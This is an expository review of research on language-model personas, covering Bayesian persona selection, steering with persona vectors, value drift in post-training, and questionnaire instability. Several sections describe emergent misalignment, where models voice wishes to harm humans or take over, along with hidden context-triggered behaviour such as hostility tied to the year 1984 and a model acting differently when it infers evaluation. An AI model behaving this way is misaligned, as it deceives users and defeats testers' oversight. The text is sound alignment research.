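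Many current models have no such biases. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out which other weights can absorb the shift in models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon, and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of an irritable robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate, recomputing the change for every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the changed model chose the same token as the original every time. In the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that is common in practice, it matched 87.5% of the time, and a more numerically stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

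Dherin and colleagues point out that the hardware never computes $\Delta W$, and that the equivalence holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Since the formula applies even to an untrained network, which can't learn values from a conversation, it doesn't prove that a model learns from its context or that a persuasive user really changes its values. They also show that the successive changes, as each new token arrives, have the form of gradient descent, the procedure that developers use for training, but they concede that one can write any series of additive changes in that form.

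Their experiments are better evidence of learning. They trained a small transformer on linear regression, then compared the implicit changes from reading examples with the changes from fine-tuning on them. Both reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. It remains an open question whether anything similar holds when the context is a conversation about ethics.

The same researchers looked for a single weight change that could replace a context for every token. In a one-layer transformer, again on linear regression, they fitted one matrix to the changes for up to 100 sample tokens. The matrix worked better on new tokens as they used more samples, though it only approximated the context. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, later work has absorbed complex prompts into weights in this way. An operator could use this method to build a character from a system prompt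 into the model.

### Context as evidence about a persona

The formula for $\Delta W$ applies to every context in the same way, so it can't be used to predict which ones will change a model's character. For that, researchers often use a higher-level description, in which text is evidence about who is producing it. To predict how a document continues, it helps to work out whether its author is a lawyer or a teenager. A model trained on prediction may similarly work out who is speaking in its own part of a conversation. The persona selection model applies this idea to assistants.

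Let $D$ be the default persona, the assistant character that a post-trained model expresses when nothing in the context asks for another, and let $V$ be some other persona, say a villain. After the text $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(V \mid x)}{P(D \mid x)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(x \mid V)}{P(x \mid D)}.$$

The prior odds, $P(V)/P(D)$, measure how probable the villain persona is relative to the default persona before the model has any context. The likelihood ratio, $P(x \mid V)/P(x \mid D)$, measures how much more likely the text $x$ is in a conversation with the villain than in one with the default persona. Training fixes both the prior odds and the rule that assigns a likelihood ratio to each possible text, while the context determines which text the rule applies to.

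Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the default persona, and each turn multiplies the odds for the villain by 1.5. After $n$ turns, the odds for the villain are $1.5^n$ to 99.

| Turns | Odds, villain to default | Probability of the villain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 99 | 5% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 99 | 21% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 99 | 47% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 99 | 57% |
| 16 | 656.8 to 99 | 87% |
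| 20 | 3,325 to 99 | 97% |

Every turn supplies the same amount of evidence, but the probability moves slowly at first and then quickly, and the odds reverse at the twelfth turn. A tester would therefore report a stable model if they stopped after four turns, but a collapse if they compared turn 8 with turn 16.

A stronger prior helps less than one might expect. If post-training raised the prior odds a hundredfold, to 9,999 to 1, the reversal would come at turn 23, only eleven turns later. Keeping the original odds but reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would delay it to turn 21. If the turns didn't favour the villain at all, the factor would be 1 and the odds would stay the same however long the conversation lasted.

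Multiplying the factors requires the turns to be independent given the persona, which means that once we know the persona, knowing one turn must not help us predict the next. Real conversations constantly break this assumption. A user who makes the same request five times hasn't provided five separate pieces of evidence. The model's own replies are also part of the context, and they depend on everything before them. A villainous reply, perhaps an unlikely sample, becomes evidence for the villain persona at the next turn.

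*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a result that looks like this updating. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt and measured how improbable each token was under the model. Over the first 20 tokens, the text was two to three times as surprising as it was under the matching role prompt. By token 80 most of the gap had closed, as if the model had moved from the assistant toward the character.

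A less interesting explanation is that any distinctive style becomes easier to predict once a model has seen a few lines of it. G. calls the Bayesian reading speculative and reports a case that doesn't fit it. The model played one persona and judged whether it had written a text that was actually by another. The obvious Bayesian test was to compare how surprising the text was to each of the two personas, but this predicted the judgments badly for evaluators far from the assistant, such as the dragon. Comparing how surprising the text was to the evaluator and to the assistant worked better, even though the assistant hadn't written it.

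### How well the Bayesian model fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the idea quantitatively in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model also from 2024, and asked it whether it would say certain statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 similar questions, each answered as a particular persona would. Three of the personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and two held nihilistic views. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing.

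They also steered the model, which means that they changed its activations directly. They took the average difference between its activations for answers that fitted the persona and for answers that didn't, and added a multiple $m$ of this difference at one layer. Their model of the results is

$$\log \text{odds} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ stands for the prior log odds and $N$ is the number of examples. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. On this account steering acts like a change to the prior, while examples act as evidence, and the two simply add up.

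For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the observed ones at 0.98. The predicted number of examples at which the persona took over correlated with the observed number at 0.97. For two other small models, the takeover-point correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also fitted well (0.98), but it switched to the persona after only a few examples.

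The exponent $1-\alpha$ is less than 1, so each further example adds less evidence than the one before. The constant factor of 1.5 in the villain example is therefore too simple. Suppose, for illustration, that the first turn still multiplies the odds by 1.5 but the evidence grows with the square root of the number of turns. The reversal then comes at turn 129 instead of turn 12. Extrapolating from the first few turns of a conversation requires knowing how the evidence grows with the number of turns.

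The finding that examples and steering add up in log odds is a real discovery about these models, but it doesn't show that the models represent a probability for each persona. The formula seems to be ordinary logistic regression with Bayesian names for its terms. An S-shaped curve can arise in many ways, and with four fitted constants per persona, a high correlation is not so surprising. Bigelow and colleagues also estimate the prior from the same behaviour that it is supposed to explain. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that nobody knows the true prior over personas in a pretrained model, so there is no correct answer to compare an estimate with. Its own evidence comes from activations, where it described a model's internal state as a mixture of three persona directions. As statements from one persona accumulated, the share of that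 persona's direction rose to 0.96 on average.

The experiments were also simpler and more uniform than a real conversation. Every example had the same format and favored the same behavior, and the model only had to adopt a persona or not. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many random sequences of examples, so the model's behavior in an individual conversation could be much more erratic. Very strong steering reduced the answers to chance level, and in one other model steering had no clear effect.

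### The same evidence in different forms

Evidence should count the same no matter how it is written. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coin tosses, where the correct answer is known. If an ideal observer starts with no preference and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This gives 50% after 4 heads in 8 tosses and also after 32 heads in 64. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first estimate rises to 65%, but the second rises only to 55% because it was already based on more tosses.

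Li and colleagues gave models the results of 64 coin tosses, either listed in order or summarized as counts. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, the old evidence is worth 64 tosses in either format. Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the ordered list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary between 9 and 151. In Qwen3.8-27B the summary could count about four times as much as the list, while in the much larger Qwen3.5-397B it could count less than half as much. The wording of the question also mattered. For Qwen3.5-397B, the same summary was worth 9 tosses when the model was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it was asked how probable heads was on the next toss.

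Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones, but reasoning helped. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts, added the new tosses to them, and gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, whereas GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. So the problem is not universal, and it may be fairly small in the best models.

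Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate their evidence again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. This explanation fits with how attention works. In one test, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything after the record. The network had computed the keys and values for the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones visible, so those vectors could have carried a summary forward. But Llama-3.1-8B kept only about a third of its original estimate and less than a third of the weight behind it.

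Steering gave a similar result. Li and colleagues changed two small models' activations once, at the end of a record, so that their predictions matched those from a different record. Sixteen new tosses mostly erased the change, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change lasted about as well as an estimate the model formed naturally. Steering applied throughout shifts the log odds by a constant amount that evidence doesn't remove, as Bigelow and colleagues describe, but the effect of a single intervention can evidently be much more fragile.

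These experiments did not involve choosing a persona, so their numbers shouldn't be assumed to apply to personas. But if personas work similarly, the likelihood ratio for a turn depends on its form as well as its content. Fifty cruel jokes in a conversation, a note in a memory file that the user enjoys cruel jokes, and an instruction to be cruel might all produce the same next reply, yet differ greatly in how easily a later turn could restore the default persona. When an agent compresses hours of work into a summary, the summary may therefore preserve what the model would do next but change how easily later turns could alter that behavior.

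A defender of the Bayesian picture could reasonably reply that the form of the record may matter for personas, even though it is irrelevant by construction for coins. An instruction to play a villain suggests a game, while fifty sincere villainous exchanges suggest something else, and a rational reader would treat them differently too. The defender can therefore give each form of text its own likelihood. But then a model fitted to question-and-answer examples, like the one from Bigelow and colleagues, can't predict the effect of a summary or an instruction until someone measures that as well.

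### Weights or context?

When a model says something cruel in the middle of a long conversation, the cruelty can't be attributed to the model or the conversation alone, because the probability $P_w(y \mid c)$ depends on both the weights and the context. But a difference in probability can be attributed to one of them if the other is held fixed. Suppose two models read the same twelve turns of villainous conversation, one starting with prior odds of 99 to 1 for the default persona over the villain and the other with 9,999 to 1. The villain's probability rises from 1% to 57% in the first model and from 0.01% to 1.3% in the second. The context explains why the first model changed during the conversation, and the weights explain why it changed so much more than the second.

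Dherin and colleagues show that any effect of context on a token is equivalent to some change of weights. An operator can also use a fitted matrix to turn a prompt into an approximate, permanent change. We therefore can't separate the two by saying that a change in the weights alters the model itself while a change in the context alters only its circumstances. The important differences are how many tokens a change affects and how long it lasts. A prompt's effect ends with the conversation unless something saves the text. When it ends, the prior odds return to 99 to 1.

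How easily a conversation leads a model away from its default persona depends on how strongly post-training favours that persona, how much each kind of text counts against it, and what users write.

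## The default persona that post-training installs

The villain example assumed odds of 99 to 1 for the default persona. In a real model, training has to produce those odds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic's alignment blog, offers an account of how it does so. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet. The researchers say the idea isn't new, but they named it and collected the evidence for it.

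The claim about pretraining is probably less controversial, since predicting a text well requires some model of the people in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same ability lets a base model act as a crude assistant. In 2021, researchers showed a base model fourteen conversations in which an assistant had been helpful, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

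### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* treats post-training as Bayesian updating. Each training example pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a response $y_i$ and counts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. If $h$ is a hypothesis about that character (that it is rude, say), then after $n$ examples

$$P(h \mid \text{training}) \propto P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

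Pretraining supplies $P(h)$ and the post-training examples supply the product. Together they set the prior odds with which every conversation begins, and the context then updates those odds. Post-training leaves a distribution over possible assistants, some more patient or more honest than others, so the assistant need not be a single consistent character. Which one a user gets still depends on the context and on chance.

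Developers adjust the weights by gradient descent rather than by computing this product, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not fully support equating fine-tuning with Bayesian conditioning. Post-training can also teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so on their account the model learns that the assistant knows it.

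Some evidence for the account comes from what assistants write. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. An assistant that inherits traits from human characters might well write such things. But human writers say "our" in almost any text about human biology, so a model that merely copied common phrases would also write "our".

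The evidence from inside the networks is harder to explain away. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active on any given text. One feature is active both when Claude Opus 4.5 fails to reveal something it knows and when it reads stories about people who conceal their thoughts. Templeton and colleagues found features that are active on text by sarcastic or secretive people, and adding these to a model's activations made the assistant sarcastic or secretive. Post-training seems to create few new features. Minder and colleagues put the share of new features at under 1% in the case they studied. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret, in which case this research overstates how much the assistant inherits.

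Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistant behaved better when the data had included more text about well-behaved AI systems, and worse when it had included more about malign AI. The default persona therefore depends partly on pretraining, although post-training makes it the default.

### Persona vectors

A trait can correspond to a direction in activation space. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how Chen and colleagues extract such a direction, called a persona vector, from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. They compare responses that show the trait with responses that don't, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other:

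$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues steered models with vectors of essentially this kind. Adding a positive multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and adding a negative one suppresses it. A developer can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations extend along $v$, without changing them.

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that adding a vector caused the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning data also strengthened or weakened the same vectors. This suggests that the network relies on these directions even without intervention, which adding vectors wouldn't show by itself. Changing the context and changing the weights can therefore push a model in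 the same direction, as one would expect if both serve as evidence about one set of characters. Later researchers extracted ten vectors, two for each dimension of the Big Five model of personality, and combined them to control several traits at once.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this approach to whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. Three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, so each model gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded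 the responses that did not play the role and averaged the activations separately for full and partial performances, so one role could produce two vectors. The models also answered the questions as themselves.

This left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, each a list of thousands of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most (the first component), then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If all the vectors lay close to a straight line, the first component would explain nearly all the variance. Explaining 70% of the variance took between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, which is few for such varied roles.

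This is partly because each role vector averages many responses to the same questions, which removes most of what is particular to any one answer. In 18,777 individual responses from a collection of chats, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and syntax.

The first component was very similar across the three models. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between any two of them, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Lu and colleagues then located the default persona on each of the first ten components, using a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the first component, it was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine, its distance from the nearer end was between 0.27 and 0.50 (the middle of the scale), so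 the default persona is extreme only on the first of these components. The other components were less similar across the models. The second runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and procrastinators in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma.

The partial performances may have helped produce this result. By definition, the model keeps its AI identity in partial performances and drops it in full ones, so distance from the assistant is one of the main ways the data vary. But when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, they found a similar first component, with conscientious and calm at one end and flippant and bitter at the other.

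Lu and colleagues also defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, as the default persona's vector minus the average vector of all the fully played roles, and tested whether moving a model's activations along it changes behaviour. Qwen normally still gives its own name when a system prompt tells it to be a debugger. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed further, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code. Pushing toward the assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play villainous roles. Some ordinary conversations also move a model along this axis.

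To find out whether post-training creates these directions, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the responses that the post-trained version had written. The base model's components were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. This shows that the base model already distinguishes characters along the same lines, but it was only reading the roles, so it might not play them in the same way. In a more direct test, they steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the Assistant Axis from each post-trained model to the activations of its base model, which then completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists, consultants and similar helpers more often, and religious callings less often. This suggests that post-training built on an existing region of helpful human characters and later added other associations, such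 as being an AI.

None of the models is a frontier model, and none reasoned in writing before answering. Lu and colleagues also think that the assistant probably does not correspond to a straight direction, and that some of the persona may be in the weights without showing in the activations. They conclude that post-training steers models toward one region of persona space but only loosely tethers them to it.

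### When the default takes shape

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the views that models expressed through both stages. As four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights went through training, the researchers regularly asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers per question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's value on a topic as these three probabilities, each averaged over all the model's answers on that topic.

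The values shifted early in supervised fine-tuning, toward the stances most common in the training data. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an AI assistant, raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged but raised support by 0.15. About 72% of the WildChat examples on the tested topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach views about immigration.

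Preference optimization on two popular datasets had much less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal. Some of their figures are larger than that description suggests. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. A plausible reason for the generally small effect is that the two responses in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in tone or length. This helps explain why Trhlik and colleagues took post-training to be mostly a matter of style.

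To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the three methods, now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the preferred answers opposed the stance learned in fine-tuning, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them. Proximal policy optimization, which penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, changed almost nothing in either direction. So preference optimization can change a model's values, but it needs data with contrasting values and a method that allows the change.

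The models were small, and a neutral answer about immigration may reflect a cautious style more than a value. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning also drives safety behaviour in Google's Gemini.

Developers who want a particular character can write it down and train a model to have it. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues do this for three small open models and 11 personas. They write a constitution for each persona by hand, generate pairs of responses for DPO, and then fine-tune the model on synthetic introspective text. All three models had already been through ordinary post-training, so the procedure replaces one default with another. Response pairs based on a constitution presumably differ in character and not only in tone, which would supply the contrast that standard datasets lack.

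Under the persona selection model, a trained character should resist attempts to shift it better than one described in a system prompt, because training sets the prior odds. But in the villain example, better prior odds only delayed the reversal. For the character to withstand a persistent user, training would also have to reduce how much each turn shifts the odds, perhaps by including conversations in which a user tries to change the character and fails.

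### Narrow training with broad effects

If one persona governs behaviour across many settings, training that targets one setting should affect the others too. Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then produced text expressing a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They can ask the same questions before and after the training, which isolates what the weights contribute.

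Marks and colleagues explain the result as an inference about character. Suppose careless programmers are 100 times as common as malicious ones in the pretraining data, and a malicious programmer would write any given insecure example with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.3. Each example then triples the odds that the programmer is malicious, which reach 81 to 100 after four examples and 243 to 100 after five. Thousands of examples would leave no real doubt.

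If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, so the odds would have stayed the same. In experiments with a technique called inoculation prompting, researchers added such a request to the training prompts and kept the insecure code, and the models didn't become broadly misaligned. This result is good evidence for the account, because the request left the training responses unchanged and altered only what they implied about the assistant.

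In the LessWrong comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, a critic objected that the account would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, the critic argued, so if models trained on it had stayed friendly, that could also have been explained as a correct inference about character. A co-author replied that the training examples look egregious, with security holes that appear for no apparent reason. The critic answered that ordinary developers do such things every day, for example opening a file to all users to get rid of an error message. Another comment estimated that about a sixth of the examples were unprompted commands of that kind.

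The critic is right that careless programmers are far more common, but in the calculation above, five examples were enough to outweigh that. How much each example shifts the odds depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, which neither side measured. If careless programmers were as likely as malicious ones to write each example, the ratio would be 1 and no number of examples would change the odds. The critic conceded that another result is harder to reinterpret. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. The critic's request for predictions made in advance still seems fair, since most of the evidence came before the post.

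Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned versions. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it reduced the misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning thus seems to have made the model more likely to adopt a character it had already learned in pretraining.

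These experiments show that in many contexts the model draws on something common stored in its weights. They don't show that the persona occupies a part of the network separate from the model's other abilities. Suppressing the feature in the model's activations also undoes the effect, without changing the weights again. The results have mixed implications for stability. A model whose dispositions change together has something like a character, which is more than critics of model values usually grant. But because they change together, a narrow set of examples can change a large part of that character at once.

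### Changes that appear only in some contexts

A change in the weights can also stay hidden until a particular context brings it out. *The Persona Selection Model* cites a model that Betley and colleagues trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training contained no examples of it doing so.

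Suppose one conversation in 10,000 mentions the year 1984, and the Terminator model is hostile in all of these and in no others. A tester who samples 5,000 conversations at random has a 61% chance of never seeing the hostile character, since $0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.61$. The default behaviour would look the same as before, even though the function from context to output had changed in a way that matters. The weights hold the disposition to turn hostile when the year is 1984, but the hostile behaviour requires both the weights and the date.

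In another experiment, Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents describing it as a model that adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. After training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but if a model had learned to be honest only under evaluation, every test it recognised would overstate its honesty with users.

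The persona selection model is consistent with all of these cases, because it allows the context to select among the characters that training has left available. If the context does this, predicting a language model's behaviour requires knowing both its default character and which contexts call up the others. Tests of the default character don't show which contexts those are.

### How much the persona explains

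Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant persona accounts for everything an AI assistant does. One extreme is what they call the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. The other is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network has alien goals of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. The network could also be simulating another human-like character who plays the assistant, perhaps unfaithfully, or a story in which the assistant turns bad without ever having planned to.

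They place the router view between the extremes. On this view, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Their example has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose that post-training rewards knowledgeable answers but also rewards denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive the user even though neither character says anything it believes is false, and researchers who studied either character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

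Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that set off a user's turn. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. This counts against strong forms of the shoggoth view, since a network with its own goals should show some sign of them outside the normal chat format.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The coin would decide whether the assistant should calculate a probability for two dice or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, and the message broke off just before the result. In 88% of the continuations the coin selected the dice task, and in 1% it selected the poisoning task. Across 50 variants of the test, the model systematically favoured the tasks that the assistant prefers, while its base model typically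 chose each outcome about equally often. Post-training had therefore affected text that wasn't in the assistant's voice. That could mean that the network itself has acquired the assistant's preferences, or that the assistant's traits leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to tell which explanation is right, and it is a further question which of these entities, if any, has the values.

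The answer may also change as training changes. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would give goals outside any persona more opportunity to develop, though their account did not seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A commenter on LessWrong expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the assistant until distinguishing it from the network no longer makes sense.

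Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the network was portraying an assistant that both suspects a trick question and knows the answer. A simpler explanation is that the weights contain a habit tied to the form of the question and unrelated to the assistant's character or values.

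## Sensitivity to wording, order and format

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the wording, order or format of a question changes but its meaning does not. Habits tied to the form of a question are one source of it. It matters here because much of the evidence about models' values comes from questionnaires. If a model supports free trade when the options run from "agree" to "disagree" and opposes it when they run the other way, we have learned something about how it handles lists of options but little about its politics.

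### One questionnaire in 250 orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave models two personality questionnaires hundreds of times, in tests they call PERSIST. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, such as "Is talkative". The Short Dark Triad has 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, such as "Most people can be manipulated". The model rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and had to reply with a single digit. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 random orders. In other runs, they used 100 paraphrases of each item, which another model wrote and two of the researchers checked.

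Most runs in PERSIST used temperature 0, which practically rules out sampling as a cause of variation. The items came one at a time in a single conversation, so the model answered each with all the earlier items and its own answers in context. Shuffling the items changes that context, but it would have no effect if each item had a fresh conversation. Any order effect in PERSIST therefore comes from earlier questions and answers influencing later answers.

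Even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that gives an item a 4 in 225 of the orders and a 5 in the other 25 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$ on that item. But an average of 0.3 could also come from a model whose answers to three quarters of the items never change and whose answers to the rest have a standard deviation of 1.2. That would be more worrying, since a model with a standard deviation of 1.2 on an item may well agree with it in one order and disagree with it in another.

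The evidence about very large models is more limited than the headline suggests. In the version published in March 2026, Tosato and colleagues count 25 models in the abstract and 29 in the methods section, but most of the tests used 23. Only four of those 23 had more than 50 billion weights, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, had more than 400 billion. The larger DeepSeek models and two Claude models were tested only in a comparison of reasoning with non-reasoning, at temperature 0.6.

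### Size, history and reasoning

Larger models gave less variable answers. They also described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and open and as less neurotic and manipulative, often beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that extreme scores could reduce variation by themselves. If a model's average answer to an item is 4.9, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.62, whereas an average of 3 allows a deviation of up to 2. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from answers being close to the end of the scale.

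Compared with asking each item alone, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made the 19 smaller models more variable and the four larger ones less variable. Larger models may be better able to treat their earlier answers as evidence of who is answering, and so stay in character. The reported p-value for the four larger models is below 0.001, but a signed-rank test on four pairs can't give a value below 0.06, so the test must have compared something more numerous than models, presumably the questionnaire items. The result is then good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about other large ones. The same applies to the finding that paraphrasing added to the variation from reordering in the larger models but had no significant effect in the smaller ones.

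Reasoning before answering generally made answers more variable, but it often lowered perplexity, a measure of how improbable a response is under the model that gives it. Tosato and colleagues find this paradoxical, but random sampling may explain it. They ran these tests at temperature 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. A model that answers immediately makes one random draw, whereas a model that reasons first may make hundreds, and its reasoning can end up favouring a 4 in one run and a 5 in the next. Once the reasoning is written, the digit is nearly certain, so its probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the reasoning that led to it. Reasoning made models more consistent in the coin-toss experiments of Li and colleagues, but those questions had a correct answer for the reasoning to reach, and it is hard to say what the correct answer to "Is sometimes shy, inhibited"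 would be for a language model.

Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaires to check whether such human-centred items were causing the variation in answers. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.

They also suggest that inconsistency may be a sign of misalignment, on the grounds that prompts for misaligned personas increased it. The evidence for this is weak. A prompt based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia increased variation, but schizophrenia isn't a form of misalignment, and an antisocial prompt had no significant effect.

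### Whether the architecture is to blame

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but their own results count against this. All 23 models in the main tests are transformers, yet variation fell with size, and the larger models became more consistent when given conversation history or told to answer as a Buddhist monk or a teacher. If the architecture ruled out consistency, these changes shouldn't have helped so much.

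The weaker claim that nothing in the architecture makes a model consistent is easier to defend. Training would have to make it consistent by removing the effect of differences that shouldn't matter.

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tested whether training can make a model's answers less variable. They fine-tuned five small or old models on about 2,100 essays by people whose Big Five traits were known. The models filled in a personality questionnaire in three formats, answering with numbers, phrases or letters. Fine-tuning reduced the variability by roughly 15% to 33%, so a good deal of it was not built into the architecture.

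But the models had not acquired the intended personalities. Each trait is either high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles, so a random guess is right 3% of the time. No fine-tuned model reproduced more than two of the 32. The best score was three, from Gemma 7B before it was fine-tuned on the essays. Rajput and colleagues also calculated the variability over all 32 instructed profiles. If their figure includes differences between profiles, part of the reduction could come from the fine-tuned models giving more similar answers across profiles. A model that answered 3 to everything would have no variability, so a test of consistency needs to be paired with a test of whether the answers are right.

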